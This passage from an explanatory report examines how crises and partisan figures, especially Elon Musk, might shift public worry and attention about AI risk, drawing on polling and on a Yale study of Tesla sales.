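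The opposite theory is that worry spreads, so that one danger makes a person more anxious about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this affect generalisation. The small rises in concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment fit this theory better than the theory that worry is finite.

Covid-19 was a much bigger shock than an election or a budget dispute, so if it did not reduce worry about climate change, everyday politics probably won't reduce worry about long-term AI risk. However, the British public had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that concern about it had become hard to shift. Fewer people have settled views on losing control of AI, and newer worries may fade more easily.

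The finding on attention matters more for policy because people who still worry about a danger but no longer talk about it put less pressure on politicians. Bevan and Jennings found that speeches follow what the public calls the most important problem. Many American voters were in roughly this position in November 2026, expecting harm from AI but ranking the economy and the state of democracy above it.

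A long loss of attention could also eventually reduce worry. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening, and that the risk seemed less dangerous to people who were not thinking about it (CU Boulder, 2020). That would make the distinction between attention and worry less reassuring over years than over months.

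### Whether a partisan figure changes who worries

Politics could also change which people care about AI risk without changing how many do. If voters link a cause to a politician or businessman they dislike, some will abandon it, while his supporters may take it up. This shift could make legislation on AI risk harder to pass, because most bills in the US Senate need votes from both parties.

American voters had not split far along party lines on AI by 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, although Republicans were more likely to trust the government to regulate it. Most Republican voters also favoured government safety testing in a Future of Life Institute poll in May 2026. Neither poll suggests that Republican voters had adopted Sacks's view that people exaggerate the danger.

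Experiments on "CEO activism", when chief executives take public positions on political issues, show roughly how much a famous executive's endorsement can change opinion. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel tested how criticism by Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, affected support for a religious freedom law in Indiana. The criticism reduced support by about as much when they attributed it to a politician as when they attributed it to Cook, which suggests that the argument mattered more than the person making it. However, Cook was not closely tied to either party and the law had nothing to do with AI, so the result may not apply to someone as divisive as Musk.

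The best evidence on Musk himself concerns Tesla sales. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%. The four Yale economists then compared monthly registrations of new Teslas in Democratic and Republican counties before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022.

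They faced the difficulty described in the worked example. A simple comparison assumes that Tesla sales would have followed parallel trends in both kinds of county without Musk's politics, but sales in Democratic counties had already been growing faster. The economists estimated how much the trend changed after October 2022, and separately compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars. Both methods gave similar results. They calculated that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more vehicles in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 1 million to 1.26 million more.

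Industry analysts doubted the Yale study's estimates of lost Tesla sales, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The estimates imply that Tesla would otherwise have sold about a million cars a year, but its best year in the United States was 2023, with around 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham, a co-author, replied that Tesla could have produced that many. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size because it matches the polls.

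Fortune (2025) presented the study as support for the Tesla investors who had asked Musk to step back from DOGE and give the company more attention. But the economists estimated how buyers reacted to his politics, not what Tesla lost because he was busy, so their result doesn't show whether government work took up his time.

The most useful finding for AI is that the customers Tesla lost moved to other electric and hybrid cars almost one for one, and sales of those cars rose by 17% to 22%. Democrats who had turned against Musk seem to have kept their reasons for wanting such a car and switched brands. People worried about AI could likewise stay worried and listen to Yoshua Bengio or Bernie Sanders instead of Musk. The comparison is imperfect because a car buyer gets something useful from any brand, whereas a voter who stops thinking about superintelligence loses nothing immediately.

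Musk may also have alienated Democrats without attracting Republicans. Gillingham and colleagues cite survey research by Flores and others, who found that his public persona reduced support for Tesla among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. If his warnings about AI had the same effect, they would reduce Democrats' support for addressing AI risk without increasing Republicans' support. But Musk also builds and sells AI, so Democrats who dislike him could just as easily become more afraid of AI because of his involvement.
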